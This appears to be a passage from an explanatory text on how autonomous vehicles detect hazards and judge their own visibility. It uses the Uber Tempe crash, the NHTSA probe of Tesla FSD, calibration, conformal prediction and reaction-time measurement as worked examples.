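Designers can reduce both errors at once by using better sensors or software, or by taking more readings. A car that takes ten readings a second could wait for five that agree before it brakes, which accounts for the extra half second in the stopping example. Waiting reduces errors caused by noise, but not those caused by gaps in what the software has learned, as with the caged ambulance.

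Where to set the detection threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error can do. A car that misses a pedestrian may kill her, while one that brakes hard for nothing may cause the driver behind to run into it. In an autonomous weapon's target recognition, a false alarm may kill a civilian.

After the sensors detect an object, the planner also needs an estimate of where it is going. Tracking software estimates velocity by comparing positions over time, and the estimate is poor if the record is too short. Suppose each position is wrong by about 0.2 metres. Two positions taken 0.1 seconds apart give a velocity with a typical error of 2.8 m/s, about twice walking speed, which is too large to distinguish a pedestrian who is crossing from one who is standing still. Positions taken a second apart reduce the error to about 0.3 m/s. If the software discards the record whenever it reclassifies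 the object, the larger error returns each time.

Even if the measured position is accurate to the centimetre, a wrong label can also make the forecast wrong, as with the cyclist mistaken for a post. The planner then detects no conflict and the machine continues, or it detects the conflict too late for the machine to stop.

### The crash in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software was experimental and Uber changed it within the year, but the crash remains unusually well documented. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed it from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

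The car was a Volvo SUV whose driving system used radar, lidar and eleven cameras. It was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry road with streetlights, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The car recorded no sensor failures.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
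| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the car recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
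| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | (no change) | The operator turns the wheel; speed is 39 mph |

The car detected the woman early enough to stop. She was about 107 metres away 5.6 seconds before impact. Even with a one-second delay, the car could have stopped in less than 50 metres by braking at 7 m/s², the most its software allowed.

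The system lost this time because its label for the object kept changing. After each change, the software made a new forecast without using the object's previous positions. The radar had estimated the woman's speed, but 0.4 seconds later, when the lidar took over, the system treated her as a new object with no known speed. It predicted that unknown objects would stay where they were and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes, so none of these forecasts had her crossing the road.

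The system never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk. This gap was easy to discover, because Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing that way.

The final delay was a one-second pause before any emergency braking, called action suppression. Uber added it because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently for no reason. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the operator could intervene, but the system did not warn her. If the car could no longer avoid a collision after the pause, it slowed down gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

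Removing the pause alone would probably not have prevented this collision. The decisive errors came in the four seconds before the pause. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking. Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the speed by only about 10 mph.

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. She was looking down towards her phone from six seconds before impact until about one second before, and the agency named her inattention as the probable cause. Four nights after the crash, police put an officer in dark clothes with a bicycle at the scene, and a colleague driving the same car could see her from 194 metres. In the car's dash-camera video, the victim appears only about two seconds before impact, some 40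 metres away. This comparison overstates the human eye's advantage, because the police driver was moving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. Still, the NTSB warned that the video probably did not show what the operator could have seen, and its investigators found the road considerably brighter than it looks in the video.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for deciding between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

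By the time Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it had changed most of this. The new software kept an object's past positions when the label changed, and it accounted for the possibility that pedestrians might cross anywhere. Uber removed the pause, let the car brake hard even if it could only soften the impact, and let braking build faster, at up to 20 m/s² per second. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software identified the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and avoided the crash. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, where a car needs far less room to stop and can use a more cautious detection threshold.

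### Sensor fusion and shared failures

Uber's car had three kinds of sensor, any of which might have compensated for another's weakness. Combining their data into one picture of the scene is called sensor fusion. In the simplest form of fusion, the software averages the sensors' estimates, weighting each by 1/σ², where σ is that sensor's typical error. If two independent sensors measure the distance to a parked car with typical errors of 3 and 4 metres, the combined estimate has a typical error of 1/√(1/3² + 1/4²) = 2.4 metres, which is smaller than either sensor's error alone.

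This works only if the weights are right. If they are wrong, an extra sensor can make the estimate worse. Suppose fog increases the first sensor's error from 3 metres to 12, but the software still uses the old weights. The combined error becomes 7.8 metres, almost twice the error of the second sensor alone.

Experiments with real detection software show a similar pattern. In *RAF* (2026), adding lidar to one system that used a camera and radar raised its average precision in bad weather from 41.5 to 66.4. Average precision is a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. Adding a camera to systems that used lidar and radar always helped in normal weather but gave mixed results in bad weather. With a camera, one of these systems located objects in three dimensions less accurately in five of seven weather conditions. *RAF* proposes judging how reliable each sensor is at the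 time and combining the data accordingly, which made the system less vulnerable to spoiled images.

Panwar and colleagues simulated about 133,000 moments of driving, each in clear air and in three densities of fog. Detectors trained on several densities did better than those trained on one. Training directly on foggy data also worked better than cleaning up the images first, and standard measures of image quality poorly predicted whether a cleaned image would help the detector.

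Their other main finding, that radar improved detection in every density of fog, deserves more caution. They assumed that fog had no effect on the simulated radar, so part of the benefit follows from that assumption. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) makes the same assumption for fog and rain, on the grounds that nobody has a validated model of how weather degrades radar and that real-world data show stable detection. This is reasonable for fog, because radar's wavelength is much longer than the droplets are wide, but it conflicts with the hundredfold loss in extreme rain at the English testbed. The *FogDrive* scenes also contain no pedestrians or cyclists, who are harder to detect than cars. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) notes that radar gives only coarse information about an object's shape.

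**Why redundancy disappoints.** Designers often justify extra sensors by multiplying probabilities. In an invented example, two detection channels each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. But suppose a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as heavy rain. The chance of a joint miss is then

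0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse. The shared cause accounts for nearly all of it. A third channel would reduce the independent part to almost nothing, but it would leave the total at 1 in 10,000 if the same rain affected it too.

Engineers calculate such risks with fault trees, which, as Pinto describes, break an accident down into basic failures and work out its probability from theirs. The arithmetic is easy, but finding the causes that failures share is hard. These causes can be physical, like the van that hides a child from every sensor, or in the software. In Tempe, all the sensors fed one system that had no forecast for a person crossing there, so a fourth type of sensor would have made little difference.

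With redundant channels, developers must also choose again between false alarms and misses. If the car brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian, it rarely misses one, but it brakes for the false alarms of both channels. If it brakes only when both channels report a pedestrian, false alarms become rare, but it misses about 2 pedestrians in 1,000, twice as many as with a single channel. A developer who claims the benefit of redundancy should be able to explain which rule the car follows and how often each error occurs under it.

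### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla relies on cameras for its self-driving cars, while Waymo and most of its rivals also use lidar and radar. The argument for cameras is that people drive using little more than their eyes, so light must carry enough information to drive at least as well as people do. Cameras also cost much less than a full set of sensors. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also argued that extra sensors can reduce safety because the car has to choose between them when their readings conflict.

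In TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, concedes that cameras are a reasonable choice for a company that wants to "approximately match" human performance or build a driver-assistance product. He objects that the safety of such a system stops improving too early. Poor light, dust storms or something covering the lens can disable it within seconds. He describes a Waymo car that used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot after a tree branch caught in its wipers and blocked a camera. Laura Major, who runs the robotaxi company Motional, adds that developers who rely on cameras quickly reach 90% of the required performance, but that this isn't enough once nobody is at the wheel.

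Dolgov and Major both run companies that have invested heavily in lidar, and Musk runs one that has avoided it, so none of them is neutral. Musk is right that disagreement between sensors can be dangerous. Uber's software lost the radar's estimate of the woman's speed when the lidar took over. But this was a fault in how the software combined the data, and Uber was able to correct it. In the *RAF* experiments, it was the camera that sometimes made detection worse. Removing lidar and radar would end the conflict, but the car would then have nothing to check its cameras against.

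The comparison with human eyes also depends on the software. People can drive with their eyes alone because they know a great deal about how pedestrians, cyclists and lorries behave. A car whose software predicts this behaviour less well may need to measure distance directly to compensate. As software improves, cars may need these measurements less, at least on a clear day. But software can't recover information that fog or a branch kept from reaching the lens.

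A camera-only car can still be safe in fog if it slows down enough. If its cameras can detect obstacles at 20 metres, then with the braking and half-second delay of the earlier example it could drive at 12.8 m/s, or 46 km/h. A car whose radar reliably detected obstacles at 60 metres could drive at nearly twice that speed. Part of the dispute is therefore about how useful the car is in bad weather, and a regulator whose standard is a careful human driver has no reason to require the car to go faster than that driver would. But the car has to detect that visibility has fallen before it can slow down in response, which is why US regulators have investigated Tesla over crashes in poor visibility.

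Crash records can't yet show which fleet's sensors are safer. TechRadar reports that Tesla's cars drove 380,000 miles without a driver in the past year, while Waymo's have driven about 220 million in total, and the two fleets also differ in their software and where they drive. Meanwhile, a regulator can ask any developer, whatever sensors it uses, to show how far away its car detects a pedestrian in dark clothes, and how fast the car drives, under each condition in its ODD.

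## Checking whether the machine notices that it cannot see

Suppose the car in the earlier stopping example is driving at 24 m/s (86 km/h) when fog cuts the distance it can reliably see from 60 metres to 20. If it detects the change, it slows to 12.8 m/s and can still stop before hitting a stalled van. If it doesn't, it continues at 24 m/s. When the van comes into view 20 metres ahead, the car covers 12 of those metres before it brakes, and it hits the van at about 79 km/h.

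A machine's options after it detects the problem depend on whether a person is available to help. A Level 2 system can warn the driver, and a Level 3 system can ask the person at the wheel to take over. A Level 4 car has to reach what the J3016 standard calls a minimal risk condition without help, usually by slowing down and stopping somewhere safe. An autonomous weapon can hold its fire. These fallbacks carry their own risks. A car that stops in a foggy motorway lane may be hit from behind, and a driver needs time to take over, so the machine has more options if it detects the problem early.

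A blinded camera is hard to detect because it can produce the same empty list of objects as a clear view of an empty road. The software therefore needs other evidence, such as a washed-out image, a dark patch that stays in place from frame to frame, or a disagreement between sensors. A car with a detailed map can also measure visibility directly. If the map shows a road sign 100 metres ahead but the cameras don't detect it until it is 40 metres away, visibility is roughly 40 metres.

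Such checks work for problems engineers anticipated. For other problems, developers rely on the confidence the software assigns to its own results, which is useful only if it falls when the results get worse.

### Measuring calibration

A detector is well calibrated if, among all the objects it reports with confidence p, it identifies a fraction p correctly. To check this, testers need labelled data, in which people or better sensors have established what was there.

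In an invented example, a detector reports 1,000 objects in clear weather with 90% confidence and is correct on 900 of them. In fog it reports another 1,000 objects with the same confidence and is correct on 600. Its confidence matches its accuracy in clear weather but is 30 points too high in fog, and a test only in clear weather would not reveal the error.

Testing in mixed weather can also miss overconfidence in fog. Suppose a different detector, also 90% confident throughout, is right about 570 of 600 objects (95%) in clear weather and 60 of 100 (60%) in fog. It is right about 630 of 700 overall, exactly 90%, because its slight underconfidence in clear weather cancels its severe overconfidence in fog. A claim that a system is well calibrated therefore needs a separate figure for each condition in its ODD.

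Real detectors state many different levels of confidence. Testers usually sort the results into bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare confidence with accuracy in each. The most common summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of results in bin b and N is the total. It is the average gap, weighted by how many results fall in each bin.

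A low calibration error can still mislead in three ways:

- A detector that attaches 90% to everything and is right 90% of the time has an error of zero, but its confidence gives no clue about which results are wrong. Confidence also has to vary with the difficulty of the case.
- The calculation covers only the objects that the detector reported. A pedestrian it missed completely has no confidence score, so testers have to count misses separately, from an independent list of what was there.
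- Very high confidence is hard to verify. Among 1,000 objects reported with 99.99% confidence, a well calibrated detector would make an error only one time in ten, so testers would need about 100,000 objects to expect even ten errors. A hundred frames of the same parked car don't count as 100 objects, because the detector will probably make the same mistake in all of them.

Neural networks, the models behind most detection software, tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the large networks of the time were much less well calibrated than older, smaller ones. Part of the reason is that training keeps rewarding a network for assigning more probability to the right label even after it classifies nearly every training image correctly.

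They also popularised a simple remedy called temperature scaling. A network computes a raw score z for each label and converts the scores to probabilities in proportion to e^z. Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant T before this conversion, with T chosen by engineers to make confidence match accuracy on a set of labelled images. A T above 1 lowers the network's confidence without changing which label scores highest.

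To see the limitation, suppose the detector in the first example chooses between two labels, "pedestrian" and "post". A confidence of 90% corresponds to a difference in raw scores of ln 9 = 2.2, and 60% to a difference of ln 1.5 = 0.41. The right T is therefore 1 in clear weather and about 5.4 in fog. The car can pick the right one only if it has already detected the fog.

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of failure in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They compared several ways of estimating a model's confidence on photographs degraded by blur, noise and other distortions. Calibration generally worsened as the distortion increased. Methods that were well calibrated on ordinary test images, including temperature scaling, were not reliably well calibrated on the distorted ones.

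### Ensembles

Ensembles held up best in those tests, though their calibration got worse too. An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. The networks usually agree about scenes that resemble their training images. Nothing in their training makes them agree about scenes unlike those images, so their disagreement is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty.

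Suppose four networks each estimate the probability that a shape is a pedestrian. In one scene all four say 0.5. In another, two say 0.9 and two say 0.1. The average is 0.5 both times, so a planner that received only the average could not tell the scenes apart. The variance of the outcome can be divided into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between the networks

In the first scene this gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0. The networks all make the same uncertain prediction, which suggests that the image itself is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty). In the second it gives 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. Each network makes a fairly confident prediction, but most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the predictions, which suggests that the networks lack training data for such scenes. The car should slow down in both cases, but only the second result suggests that engineers should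 collect more images.

Five networks need about five times the computing power of one, which is a serious problem in a car that has to process many images a second. A less demanding method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network several times with random parts of it switched off and measures how much the answers vary.

Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks trained on the same images can all be confidently wrong about something like the caged ambulance, and adding a sixth network won't solve this.

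### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, checks whether an input resembles the training data before the system relies on the detector's output. One common method uses the list of numbers with which a network summarises each image. Engineers record these lists for the training images, and the software flags a new image if its list is too far from all of them. Other methods flag an input when the network's highest score is unusually low, or when a second model, trained to reconstruct familiar scenes, fails to reproduce it.

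All of these methods need a threshold for raising an alarm, and because unfamiliar scenes are rare, most alarms will be false even with a good monitor. Suppose a car checks one scene a second and one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar. The monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. In a million scenes, it will catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine, and a false one occurs about every 100 seconds. Few drivers would tolerate this, so the developer has to raise the threshold, require several flagged scenes in a row or make the alarm less intrusive. The first two delay or lose genuine warnings, and the third makes them easier to overlook.

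Some monitors also fail in unexpected ways. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models rated photographs of house numbers as more probable than the animals and vehicles. A monitor built on those estimates would have treated the house numbers as especially familiar.

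Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2021) created *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* for driving. They inserted objects from outside the usual categories into photographs of city streets, added photographs of real obstacles on the road, and measured how well various methods picked out the unfamiliar pixels. They concluded that the problem was far from solved even in ordinary situations. Later methods have scored considerably higher, but developers who tune a monitor against a known collection of strange objects learn less about how it will handle objects outside that collection.

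A monitor for unfamiliar input also can't replace a measurement of how far the sensors reach, because how unfamiliar an input is doesn't show how dangerous it is. A new advertisement on a bus may be unlike anything in the training data and make no difference to the driving. But a dark road with a man in black standing on it may look like thousands of training images, even though the camera can't detect him.

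### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a range or a set of labels that contains the truth at least a chosen fraction of the time. Engineers can apply it to any model without knowing how the model works, though a poor model gets wider ranges.

Suppose a car estimates the distance to pedestrians, and its developers accept that 10% of the ranges may miss the true distance. The procedure has four steps:

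1. Set aside 999 labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. For each case, calculate a score for how wrong the model was, such as the difference in metres between the estimated and true distance.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the limit. The general rule for n cases and an error allowance α is to take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and here 1,000 × 0.9 = 900.
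4. Report each new estimate plus or minus that limit. If the limit is 1.8 metres and the model puts a pedestrian at 30 metres, the range is 28.2 to 31.8 metres.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 999 earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing among the first 900.

For a classifier, the result is a set of labels, such as {pedestrian, cyclist}. A planner can then keep clear of everywhere either might go, whereas a single label would make it plan for only one of them.

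The 90% figure depends on the assumption that the new case comes from the same source as the earlier ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. Distribution shift violates this assumption. Suppose that the errors in the example follow a bell curve around zero and that fog doubles their spread. The 1.8-metre limit from clear weather will then cover only 59% of pedestrians, but the system will still label its ranges as 90% reliable.

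The 90% is also an average over all cases. If 5% of cases come from fog, a system could cover 92% of pedestrians in clear air and only 50% in fog and still average about 90%. Developers can calculate a separate limit for fog, but they need enough labelled foggy cases, and the car has to detect which limit applies.

Researchers have developed versions that tolerate some shift. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès adjust the error allowance after each prediction:

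α(next) = α(now) + γ × (target − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the last range failed to contain the truth and 0 if it succeeded, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. After a miss, the allowance shrinks and the ranges widen. Over a long run the error rate approaches the target even if conditions keep changing.

The method works only if the machine soon gets feedback on whether it was right. A car that forecasts where a cyclist will be in one second can check the forecast a second later, but it has nothing to check if it never detected the cyclist. A weapon may never receive information about whom it hit. The ranges also widen only after errors have occurred, so the method gives less protection when a car first enters fog than after it has made some errors there.

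### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, detects when its cameras can't see well. FSD is driver assistance despite its name, and Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, describes it as Level 2 software that requires drivers to pay full attention to the road. Because the driver is the fallback, the question for the regulator is whether the car warns the driver early enough.

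Tesla began removing radar from its system in mid-2021. For the camera-only version, it introduced what it calls a degradation detection system, software meant to detect poor visibility and alert the driver. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was involved in a fatal crash. The company reported the crash to the regulator on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day.

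NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024, after four crash reports. The opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covered about 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026, the agency published two more documents under the same title. In one, it closed the preliminary stage and reported its findings (NHTSA, 2026). In the other, it opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

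The agency has counted nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, the software either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA said the data raised concerns about both the original software and the update. It is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

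Tesla told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had received it. Even by Tesla's own analysis, the update offers no clear remedy for the other six. NHTSA also noted Tesla's claim, made on an April 2025 earnings call, that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare. That claim does not cover fog or dust.

Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene, as Ott reported in connection with a separate investigation into traffic violations. A footnote in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) also states that the vehicle requires active supervision and is not autonomous.

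The company's advertising has been less cautious. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, a reply to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed these statements would have little reason to take over when the view ahead turned white.

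In the letter, NHTSA also discloses that a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and asks why. Given the arithmetic above, frequent false alarms would be one plausible explanation, but a driver can easily overlook a silent yellow message, especially when looking away. NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes increased misses.

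The nine crashes show that the detection software can fail in ordinary glare and dust, but not how often. If the software warns a driver in time and he takes over, there is no crash to report, so its successes are missing from the record. Some failures may be missing too, because Tesla described limitations in its data that the agency thinks could have led to under-reporting. Human drivers also crash when the sun blinds them. Without knowing how many miles the 3.2 million vehicles drove in poor visibility, we can't tell from nine crashes whether people using FSD crash more often in those conditions than other drivers do.

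The missing figures are among those the agency has requested. It wants to know how often each version of the detection software correctly reported poor visibility, missed it, raised a false alarm or correctly stayed silent, and what threshold each version used. It also wants the records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency describes the document's content only as apparently relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

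Outsiders may not see many of Tesla's answers to NHTSA. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asks the agency to withhold marked parts of the company's first response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version.

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those about "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the alerts. That memo appears to be the latest document in the public file, with no recall or closure announced since. The open investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found the cars defective.

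### What a passing result would show

NHTSA's questions would also make a good test plan for other machines. For each kind of poor visibility, the agency asks how long the system takes to recognise the problem once it comes into view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, how soon it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it switches itself off. It also asks which conditions the system can't recognise at all, and a developer who can't name any probably hasn't looked hard enough.

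Testers can produce fog, glare and dirt of known severity on a track or in simulation, and record the machine's confidence, its accuracy and its speed as conditions worsen. To pass, the machine should meet four requirements in each condition:

- Its confidence falls about as much as its accuracy does.
- It misses few of the objects on the testers' independent list.
- It raises few enough false alarms that people will leave the monitor switched on.
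- It reacts while it can still slow down safely.

The last requirement can be hard to meet. A car that brakes gently, at 2 m/s², needs 103 metres to slow from 24 m/s to 12.8 m/s, the safe speed when visibility is 20 metres. It therefore has to detect a fog bank well before entering it, or brake hard and risk being hit from behind.

Human drivers don't always notice how poorly they can see either. The psychologists Herschel Leibowitz and Alfred Owens argued in the 1970s that drivers go too fast at night because they can still see enough to steer almost as well as by day, so they don't realise how much worse they have become at recognising pedestrians. A machine that measured how well it could see could do better than a careful human driver, and a regulator should give it credit for that.

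Passing a test is evidence only about the conditions tested, and that evidence is weakest for rare conditions. If a machine handles a particular kind of dust storm correctly in ten independent trials, its true failure rate in such storms could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A thousand trials without a failure would lower that limit to 0.3%, but testers don't have a thousand recordings of a rare storm. The machine also learned to detect objects and estimate its own confidence from data that contained few such storms, so its confidence estimates are least reliable in the conditions where their accuracy matters most.

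Relying only on the machine's own monitoring is therefore risky. A taxi operator can keep its cars in the depot when the weather service forecasts dense fog, and a commander can forbid the use of a weapon in terrain where nobody has tested it. These limits work even if the machine would have overestimated how well it could see.

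## Measuring reaction time in machines and people

A machine that has detected a hazard still needs time to act on it. Response time runs from the first evidence of a conflict to the start of an avoiding action. In an invented example, a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and brakes at 7 m/s². If the car starts braking after t seconds, it has 20 − 15t metres left and reaches her at

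v = √(15² − 2 × 7 × (20 − 15t))

| Delay before braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 0.26 s | The car just stops in time |
| 0.3 s | 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) |
| 0.5 s | 7.1 m/s (25 km/h) |
| 0.8 s | 10.6 m/s (38 km/h) |
| 1.33 s or more | 15 m/s (54 km/h) |

Reacting in 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 makes the impact almost four times as fast and gives it 14 times the energy. To judge whether a machine reacts as quickly as a person, an evaluator therefore has to measure both reaction times to within about a tenth of a second, which is harder than it sounds.

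### The parts of a machine's response time

A car's delay has five parts:

- **Exposure.** A sensor has to record the pedestrian. If a camera takes ten images a second, she may step out just after one of them and wait 0.1 seconds for the next. A lidar that rotates ten times a second has the same gap.
- **Processing.** Software turns the raw data into a list of objects.
- **Confirmation.** The system may wait for several readings to agree. At ten readings a second, requiring three adds 0.2 seconds after the first.
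- **Planning.** The software forecasts where she will go and chooses a manoeuvre.
- **Actuation.** The command has to reach the brakes, and the brakes have to begin to grip.

Response time leaves out the time the brakes need to reach full force, because the clock stops when braking starts. If the force builds up steadily, the effect is roughly the same as waiting for half the build-up time and then braking fully. Uber's test car in Tempe needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking, which was equivalent to about 0.7 seconds of extra delay. Developers who report a response time should therefore report the build-up time too.

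Robotaxi companies publish few measurements of these delays. In *Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2020) published measurements for small, slow shuttles. The delay from sensing to command averaged 164 milliseconds and ranged from 149 to 740. Sensing took about half of the average and planning only about 3 milliseconds, so a faster planner would have made almost no difference. At the typical speed of 5.6 m/s, a shuttle with the worst-case delay would travel about 3 metres further before braking than one with the average delay.

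The slowest cases matter more than the mean because a car usually has some time to spare. Suppose the pedestrian steps out at 25 metres instead of 20, so that a car can stop in time if it starts braking within 0.59 seconds. Car A always takes 0.5 seconds to start braking, while car B takes 0.2 seconds in 99 cases out of 100 and 1.2 seconds in the other. Car B's average is 0.21 seconds, less than half of car A's, but in its one slow case it hits her at 41 km/h, whereas car A always stops in time.

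Slow responses also tend to come at dangerous moments. A crowded crossing gives the software more objects to track, so it may take longest where the most people are at risk. *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed that a car's computer should respond within 100 milliseconds 99.99% of the time. Even that allows one late result in 10,000, or about one every 17 minutes at ten results a second.

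Waymo's simulator doesn't run in real time, so its engineers have to add the delays back in. According to Kusano and colleagues, they set each software module's delay to its 95th-percentile time on the road, which it exceeds in only one run out of 20. This is stricter than using averages, since the modules are rarely all slow at once. But it leaves out the slowest 5% of each module's runs, so a module that stalled for a full second once in 1,000 runs would never do so in the simulator.

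### Why people have no single reaction time

A human driver's reaction time depends on how much the driver expects the event. Marc Green (2000), in *How Long Does It Take to Stop?*, suggested about 0.7 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common signal such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for a complete surprise, such as a person running into the road.

Such figures are convenient, but a driver's response depends on much more than the driver. A man who glances at his phone for two seconds just before a child steps out can't begin to respond until he looks up. Expectation can even make the measurement meaningless. A driver following a car towards a red light may ease off before its brake lights come on, leaving no reaction to time.

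Reaction time also depends heavily on how quickly the conflict develops. In four driving-simulator experiments, a vehicle ahead braked without warning. In one, drivers following 1.3 seconds behind a vehicle that braked hard took 1.04 seconds on average to respond. In another, drivers following 2.5 seconds behind took 3.16 seconds. The second group took longer because they had more room and the danger became apparent later, not because they were worse drivers.

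Using a fixed human reaction time of 1.5 seconds can therefore mislead in both sudden and gradual conflicts. In a sudden conflict, an attentive person may react in half that time, so a machine that takes one second would look fast even though it is slower than the person. In a gradual conflict, a machine could beat the person's time simply by braking before it was necessary.

### Surprise and the ramp-up of evidence

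Johan Engström and colleagues at Waymo proposed instead measuring reaction time from the first surprising evidence of a conflict that requires a response. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that, in their view, drivers have expectations about what other road users will do and respond when evidence contradicts them.

Suppose a car approaches from a side road where it has to give way. A driver on the main road has been able to see it for several seconds but expects it to stop. She starts to be surprised when it is too close to stop without braking unusually hard. The longer it fails to slow down, the more evidence she has that it won't stop, and she brakes when that evidence reaches a threshold. A lower threshold makes her react sooner but also brake needlessly more often. Setting a machine's detector involves the same trade-off between false alarms and misses.

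One way to measure surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability the driver gave to an event before observing it. If she thought there was a 1% chance that the car would pull out, her surprise when it does is 4.6. If she thought the chance was 50%, her surprise is 0.7, and she would probably have slowed down already.

To turn this into a response time, analysts mark two moments in a recording and call the interval between them the ramp-up time. When a car ahead brakes unexpectedly, the first moment is when its brake lights come on or it visibly starts to slow. The second is when the danger should be beyond doubt, which they set as when the car's image in the following driver's view is growing by 0.05 radians a second. For a car 1.8 metres wide and 10 metres ahead, this means the gap is closing at about 2.8 m/s.

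The Waymo researchers measured ramp-up times in 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in their everyday driving. The drivers in these events were unimpaired and had their eyes on the road. The best straight-line fit was

response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

If the danger is obvious at once, the formula gives 0.63 seconds. If it takes two seconds to become obvious, the formula gives 1.57.

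The fit is rough, with ramp-up time accounting for only about 30% of the variation in response times among the 36 events. When the researchers applied the formula to the four simulator experiments, it predicted 0.94 seconds for the quickest group, close to the observed 1.04, but 2.36 seconds for the slowest, well short of the observed 3.16. They had also excluded five events in which the driver never responded. The underestimates and the exclusions make the modelled human rather fast. This is the safer direction for the error, because a machine then has to respond faster to match the model.

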